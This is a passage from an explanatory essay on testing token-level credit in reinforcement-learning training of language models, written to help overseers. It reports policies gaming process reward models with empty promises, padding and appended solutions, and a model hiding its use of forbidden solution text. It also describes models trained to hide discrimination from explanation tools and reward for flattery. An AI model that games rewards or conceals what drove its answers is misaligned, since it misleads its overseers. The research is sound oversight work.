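| Original, with SimpleRL's tokens | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL, with the original's tokens | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Original, with DAPO's tokens | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO, with the original's tokens | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

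Swapping a small share of the tokens was thus enough to transfer or erase the whole gain. This follows partly from the design, because if two models agree almost everywhere, a mixture that uses the trained model wherever they disagree is nearly the trained model. The small number of tokens needed and the gradual change in accuracy as swaps increased are more informative. The replaced tokens often looked interchangeable to a human reader, but the responses continued differently after them.

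The tokens that changed at these positions are not necessarily the ones that training rewarded. GRPO and DAPO give every token in a response the same advantage, so if change simply followed credit, it would have been spread much more evenly. The probabilities of near-certain tokens barely change whatever their credit, and pushes in opposite directions cancel over many updates. The compared texts also came from the finished models, so their tokens had never received any credit. Every difference must have come from credit on other text, through the shared parameters.

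Meng and colleagues also tried using changes in token probability to assign credit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra weight on tokens whose probabilities had recently changed more, and again with extra weight on tokens whose probabilities had changed less. Average accuracy over three benchmarks was 45.05% and 44.92%, respectively, against 42.48% for ordinary DAPO. Since both versions did about equally well, the result doesn't show that the tokens that change most should get the credit.

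### Credit on the answer and changes in the reasoning

The spillover question arises in practice when training models that reason before answering. A trainer can restrict credit to the final answer by setting the credit of every reasoning token to zero. This removes the reasoning tokens from the sum in the first-order estimate, but a probe taken from the reasoning still has inner products with the answer tokens, so the reasoning changes too unless these products cancel.

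Suppose the trainer penalises answers that mention a hint, and only the answer tokens get negative credit. If the hidden states in the answer and the reasoning have positive inner products, the output layer's part of the update also lowers the log-probability of "hint" in the reasoning, by more than that of any other token. The deeper layers could weaken or strengthen this effect, depending on how well the model distinguishes reasoning from answering.

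None of the experiments above separates the two kinds of token. Wenlong Deng and colleagues showed spillover between responses to the same question, which makes spillover within a response plausible but doesn't measure it. The single-update check could measure it directly. The trainer would save a checkpoint, give credit only to answer tokens, take one step, and measure the change in log-probability of fixed passages of reasoning that mention the hint and of similar passages that don't. With plain gradient descent, any change beyond numerical noise would have to come from the credit on the answers. With Adam, a second run with all credit set to zero would show how much of the change came from earlier batches.

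## How plausible credit misleads, and what an overseer could rely on

Someone who oversees a training run will usually see credit as coloured text. Colouring a response takes seconds, but testing the credit requires extra rollouts, checkpoints or training runs. Research on game-playing agents shows that even experts easily turn such pictures into explanations that don't hold up.

### Stories about game-playing agents

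Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents. They found 46 claims about Atari games in 11 of the 90 papers they reviewed. In all 46, researchers took the salient areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that the agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that could refute this.

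Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for such claims, stating which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and how that leads it to behave. They tested three claims of this form using versions of the games that let them move objects directly instead of painting over pixels.

Atrey and colleagues tested a popular explanation of how an agent plays Breakout, which is that it learns to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. One agent's saliency map highlighted the tunnel. If the agent was aiming at the tunnel, the highlight should have followed when the tunnel moved. But the tunnel became less salient when they shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

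In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. When the researchers changed the displayed score, the agent earned less, typically because it died early, so the score did affect play, as the saliency map suggested. But the score stayed about as salient as before, and changes in its saliency correlated only weakly (0.04 to 0.27) with changes in the agent's reward. Measurements did not support the third claim, that nearby enemies were more salient, although it had seemed clear from watching the game. Enemies' distance had no consistent relationship with their saliency, and moving them closer made almost no difference.

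The researchers chose these three claims, which all concern agents of one design, so we can't infer from them how many of the 46 published claims were wrong. They do support the paper's advice to use saliency maps to find hypotheses and to test those hypotheses by other means. A similar claim about token credit might be that "Great question!" has high credit, that the reward model therefore gives compliments higher scores, and that training will produce more of them, and each part would need its own test.

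### Two coloured responses

Papers on training methods now include heatmaps of token credit. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Chenxu Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) has one for its method, RLSD, in which the policy scores its response a second time with the correct answer in the prompt. If a token's probability is $P_S$ without the answer and $P_T$ with it, its weight is $P_T/P_S$ in a good response and $P_S/P_T$ in a bad one.

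The heatmap for a correct answer about counting cubes gives the most credit to identifying the relevant yellow cube and to the final subtraction, and less to phrases like "Looking at the image". In a wrong answer to another problem, most of the blame falls on a misread relation, $3x = 28.5$, and on the answer that follows from it, $x = 9.5$. Most people would probably have marked the same tokens.

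The figure shows that RLSD can produce a sensible pattern, but two chosen examples can't show how often it does. If meaningless credit happened to look this sensible in one response out of 50, someone looking through 500 responses would find about ten such examples. Part of the pattern also follows from the method. A model given the correct answer will assign a lower probability to a wrong one, so $x = 9.5$ should get extra blame even if the earlier misreading had already made that answer inevitable.

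The colours also exaggerate the differences. RLSD clips each ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, then averages it with a uniform weight of 1. At the start of training, the final weights lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so no token in a response can have more than about 1.22 times the weight of another. The uniform share grows until step 50 of 200, after which all tokens in a response have equal weight. A heatmap of the raw ratios could look just as vivid at step 150, even though the ratios no longer affect the update.

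RLSD averaged 56.2% on five benchmarks, against 53.9% for GRPO, but the experiments didn't include shuffled weights or replays. In Haiyue Zhang's replays, a similar change in likelihood had no detectable link to which actions mattered, though that study looked at whole turns in household tasks. Heatmaps would be more informative if they showed randomly chosen responses with a numerical scale, next to the same responses with their credit shuffled.

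### How people read coloured words

People can misread even a perfectly faithful map. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each, with every word coloured by a random importance score. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been "to the model", from 1 to 7. The colour gave the answer directly, so nothing else should have affected their ratings.

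But the ratings also depended on the word's length, capitalisation, grammatical role and sentiment, among other things. Short words got lower ratings, and words with strongly positive or negative sentiment got higher ones. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of these effects, including that of word length, on Wikipedia texts with both random scores and SHAP values.

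Readers of a colour-coded credit map would probably underrate a two-digit number and overrate a compliment with equal credit, because the compliment is longer and more emotional. In a mathematics solution, that number may be the decisive token. Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length, so printing bars or numbers instead of colours would be an easy improvement.

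Readers may also invent reasons for scores they can't explain. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) showed participants the words a classifier relied on to detect fake reviews. When participants couldn't make sense of the highlighted words, they either ignored them or made up explanations with no basis in the model's behaviour.

### Attributions made to look innocent

Pruthi and colleagues hid a classifier's use of gender by penalising attention to gendered words. In 2020, Slack and colleagues similarly hid a model's discrimination from LIME and SHAP, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains. Both tools test a model on altered inputs that rarely occur in real data. Slack and colleagues trained a model to discriminate on normal inputs but not on the altered ones, so the explanations didn't reveal the discrimination.

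The same trick could defeat credit that comes from blanking out text. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for a compliment, but only if the response has no blanks. Shapley values average each piece's effect over every order in which the pieces could be restored, and the 2 points would appear only when the last piece is restored. Each piece is last equally often, so in a response of 20 pieces, the compliment and every other piece would each get 0.1 points of the bonus. A fluent rewrite without the compliment would lose the full 2 points and expose the bonus.

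A model built to fool an explanation method has to be tailored to that method. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tests a new explanation method on classifiers that predict reoffending or loan repayment from one sensitive feature. Misleading LIME and SHAP required separate versions of these classifiers. An overseer should therefore use several kinds of edit, preferably including some the model's developer didn't know about in advance.

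Another weakness of gradient maps is that a gradient can change abruptly where the output hardly changes. The function $f(x) = |x|$ equals 0.01 at both $x = 0.01$ and $x = -0.01$, but its gradient is +1 at the first point and −1 at the second. Earlier work used this to make slight changes to images that drastically changed a classifier's saliency map but barely changed its prediction. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends such attacks to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and redirects its explanation maps without changing its predictions. P2T computes credit from a reward model's gradients, so two nearly equivalent wordings might get very different credit even if their rewards are almost equal.

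### Policies that exploit their credit

A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's errors without anyone intending it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on AIME competition problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. With a Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a Qwen reward model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. That policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

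These problems were probably too hard for such a small policy, so accuracy had little chance to rise. The high rewards were still undeserved. To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. They therefore attribute 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain, or 43%, to style. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but that doesn't mean the reasoning was correct.

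A deletion test would probably have found nothing wrong with the credit in these runs. The Qwen reward model gave full marks to an empty promise to solve the problem, so high credit on that sentence would have accurately reflected the reward. The overseer would have had to notice that the reward itself was a mistake.

How the trainer divides rewards can create further problems. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of turning the same step scores into credit. The usual way gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones. The paper's method gives it the lowest of those scores instead, and gives zero to any step after the worst one. Suppose a policy can write harmless planning steps that score 0.6 each. Writing ten of them instead of three raises the sum from 1.8 to 6, but the lowest score is still 0.6, so padding gains nothing under the minimum.

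With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. In the paper's example, the reward model had correctly given negative scores to the wrong solution steps. Adding these to the high scores for the planning steps taught the policy to plan and never solve anything. When the minimum replaced the sum, training remained stable for over 200 steps and the best version reached 49.3%.

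Cheng and colleagues found another exploit when they subtracted a baseline at every step. This penalised responses with many steps, so the policy learned to write a single, extremely long step. Even their preferred method failed at about training step 270, when the policy began to write things like "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems gave stable training and the best result, 53.3%.

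*ScalePRM* (2025) reports similar exploits with other reward designs. Some policies increased the number of steps in their solutions, and others merged all the steps into one. Others attempted the problem, then appended a different problem with its correct solution and received the full reward. Credit on the appended solution would be high, and a reader who saw only that part of the response would find that credit reasonable.

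### Telling the reward model what caused an answer

A reward model that sees only the text of a response can't detect whether the stated reasoning is what produced the response. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tried to give the reward model the missing information. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model mathematics problems and a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the book. In a second task, the Llama model had to choose a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about professions.

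Ordinary reward models encouraged the policy to hide its use of the solutions. When a reward model picked the best of 16 responses to the mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 93.3%, but the share of responses that disclosed this use fell from 2.2% to 1.2%.

Ferreira and colleagues then removed the forbidden information from the prompt and had the model answer again. If the answer changed, they added a confession to the original response before the reward model scored it, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." A stricter version added the confession only if the original answer was correct (or stereotypical) and the new one wasn't. The reward model again picked the best of 16 responses. On mathematics, the stricter version closed 39% of the gap to a model without the forbidden information, and the simpler version closed 9%. On pronouns, the stricter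 version closed 65% and the simpler version 25%.

They also trained policies on preferences from these reward models. The table shows the percentage of answers that depended on the forbidden information without saying so, using one of their two reward models and a majority of 16 samples:

| Training | Mathematics | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.7 |
| Ordinary reward model | 39.0 | 26.0 |
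| Confession whenever the answer changes | 34.6 | 11.1 |
| Confession under the stricter rule | 34.3 | 15.2 |

The confessions reduced such answers in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary training, across both reward models and two ways of generating answers. But most of the policies were still worse than the untrained model on mathematics.

The evaluation used the same comparison of prompts that determined when to add confessions, so it favours the method. An answer can also change by chance. If a model picked between two pronouns at random, the simpler rule would add a false confession half the time and the stricter one a quarter of the time. Sampling several answers to each prompt would reduce this error. The larger limitation is that someone has to know in advance which information to remove, so the method can check whether a policy used a particular solution but can't find an influence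 that nobody suspected.

### Crediting only the steps that mattered

A post called *Deliberative Credit Assignment* proposes to reward only the reasoning that contributed to the answer. One or more separate language models would divide a policy's written reasoning into steps and judge which ones helped solve the problem. The trainer would reward the tokens in those steps and give zero reward to the rest. The proposal is theoretical, with experiments planned.

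Its author argues that this would make reasoning more faithful. The reviewers see the written reasoning but not the policy's internal state, so they can assign credit correctly only if the text shows how the policy solved the problem. Faithful reasoning would get more accurate credit, so the policy would learn more from it and produce it more often over time.

The author also argues that the policy would gain nothing by fooling the reviewers, because they only divide a reward whose total is already fixed. This is an advantage over the process reward models above, whose scores the policy could raise by writing empty promises. But the method would need a rule that keeps the total constant. If every token in a useful step got the same reward, a response with more such steps would get more in total.

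Even with a fixed total, the reviewers' tastes could change the policy. Suppose that at some point in a response the policy uses each of two phrasings half the time, each leads to success 60% of the time, and the reviewers credit only the first. If the trainer uses this credit directly as a loss weight, the first phrasing gets a credit of 1 in 60% of the responses that contain it, and the second never gets any. The average push on the first phrasing's logit is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, so it becomes more common even though it is no more successful. If reviewers prefer reasoning that merely looks causal, the policy will learn to write more of it. The author lists this as a possible failure but expects it to be selected against because it wouldn't improve performance.

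The fixed total also weakens the argument that faithful reasoning would spread. A correct solution earns the same reward whether or not its reasoning is faithful. More accurate credit on a faithful solution might make the policy better at solving problems, but it wouldn't necessarily make the policy more faithful. Training also has no population of competing models from which to select the faithful ones.

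The reviewers' judgements would need testing too. In Haiyue Zhang's study, a large judge model's ratings of turns showed only a weak relationship with replay results. Zhou and colleagues found that crediting only turns with measurable progress produced no better a policy than crediting random turns did. A sensible first experiment, before any training, would be to replay the steps the reviewers call useful and an equal number of random steps.

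### Matching claims to tests and records

What an overseer should ask for depends on the claim. The table gives the weakest test that would be adequate for each, the comparison it needs, and what the developer must have saved:

| Claim | Weakest adequate test | Control | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The reward depended on this phrase" | Rewrite the response without the phrase and score it again | A rewrite of similar size that keeps the phrase | Prompts, responses, rewards, and the exact reward model or verifier |
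| "This step caused success" | Replay from just before the step, with the original and with alternatives | The same replay at random steps, with fresh seeds | Tokens, rewards, the policy checkpoint, sampling settings and seeds; for agents, the state of the environment |
| "This token drove the update" | Repeat the update with the token's credit set to zero | Zero credit on random tokens of similar probability, and an unchanged repeat | Checkpoint, optimiser state, the whole batch with its credits and original probabilities, and seeds |
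| "Training taught this habit" | Sample answers to new prompts from the checkpoints before and after training | A second run from the same checkpoint without the suspected reward | Both checkpoints, training data, reward settings and the seeds of each run |

A credit map isn't sufficient evidence for any of these claims, but it can help an overseer choose which phrases, steps or tokens to test. To check whether it does, the overseer can run the same test on tokens chosen by a shuffled map and compare the results. This comparison requires every row to include the original credit scores in the form the trainer used.

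Developers are likely to keep the least useful records, because those are the smallest. Credit scores for a million tokens take up about 4 megabytes at 32-bit precision. The parameters of a 7-billion-parameter policy, with the two running averages that Adam keeps for each parameter, take up about 84 gigabytes. Saving them at each of 500 steps would take 42 terabytes. Developers could use less storage by saving them every 50 steps, keeping every batch, and rerunning the steps in between when someone needs them. This works only if rerunning a step gives the same result each time, which the developer has to arrange before the run starts.

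### A suspected reward for flattery

Suppose an overseer sees "Great question!" in bright colours and suspects that a reward model favours flattery. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) investigates a comparable habit, the increasing mentions of goblins and gremlins by OpenAI's models. A "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those containing "goblin".

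Investigators compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature outputs higher. This was enough to make that reward a suspected cause, but the outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Rewriting them without the goblins and scoring them again would have shown whether the reward favored the goblins or the playfulness.

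To test whether flattery was rewarded, the overseer could take 400 responses with compliments and rewrite each one twice, once without the compliments and once with a neutral sentence changed instead. Suppose the average reward falls by 0.30 when the compliments are removed and by 0.05 when the neutral sentence is changed. (All the results in this example are invented.) Flattery then raises the average reward by about 0.25.

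This supports the claim about the reward but doesn't show that flattery affected the update. If all the responses in a GRPO group contain compliments and get the same bonus of 0.25, the bonus disappears from every advantage. The bonus affects the update only in groups where some responses contain more flattery than others.

Next, the overseer could replay the 400 responses from the first word, sampling four continuations after the compliment and four after a neutral opening. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.02. If that difference is 0.10 instead of the 0.25 found by rewriting, one possible reason is that the policy often adds a compliment later when it hasn't opened with one. The opening compliment would then raise the reward by less than it did in the rewrites, even though the reward model scores flattery just as highly.

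To test the claim about the update, the overseer repeats one training step with zero credit on every compliment. The probe is the log-probability of several hundred flattering openings minus that of neutral ones. Suppose the original step raises this difference by 0.020 on average, the step without credit on compliments raises it by 0.012, and the control with zero credit on other tokens raises it by 0.019. Credit on the compliments then accounts for about 0.008 of the increase, or 40%. Most of the rest comes from other tokens through shared parameters.

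The last claim is about the whole training run. Suppose 12% of answers to 1,000 new prompts contain flattery before training and 31% do afterwards. The standard error of each figure is at most 1.5 percentage points, so the increase is much larger than sampling error. The overseer then needs a second run in which the reward model scores each response with the compliments removed. If the policy from that run flatters in 14% of its answers, the reward for compliments explains most of the increase, whereas a figure of 28% would point to some other cause. Both runs need to be repeated with several seeds.

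Some of the new prompts should be unlike those that earned the reward. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy setting was on, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Some rewarded outputs had become training data for later models. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Someone who audits only one run's rewards could therefore miss a habit that came from an earlier model's outputs.

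Even the second run wouldn't show *why* the policy flatters. It might be trying to satisfy the grader, or it might have concluded that users enjoy compliments. An undated post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes this ambiguity for a policy that adopts a coding style after learning that the grader rewards it. The post proposes making the grader reward the opposite of what another authority, such as the user, wants. For flattery, the overseer could train copies of the policy to believe that the grader rewards compliments and that users dislike them, then reverse the two beliefs and check whether the copies flatter when they believe the grader rewards it or when they believe users like it.
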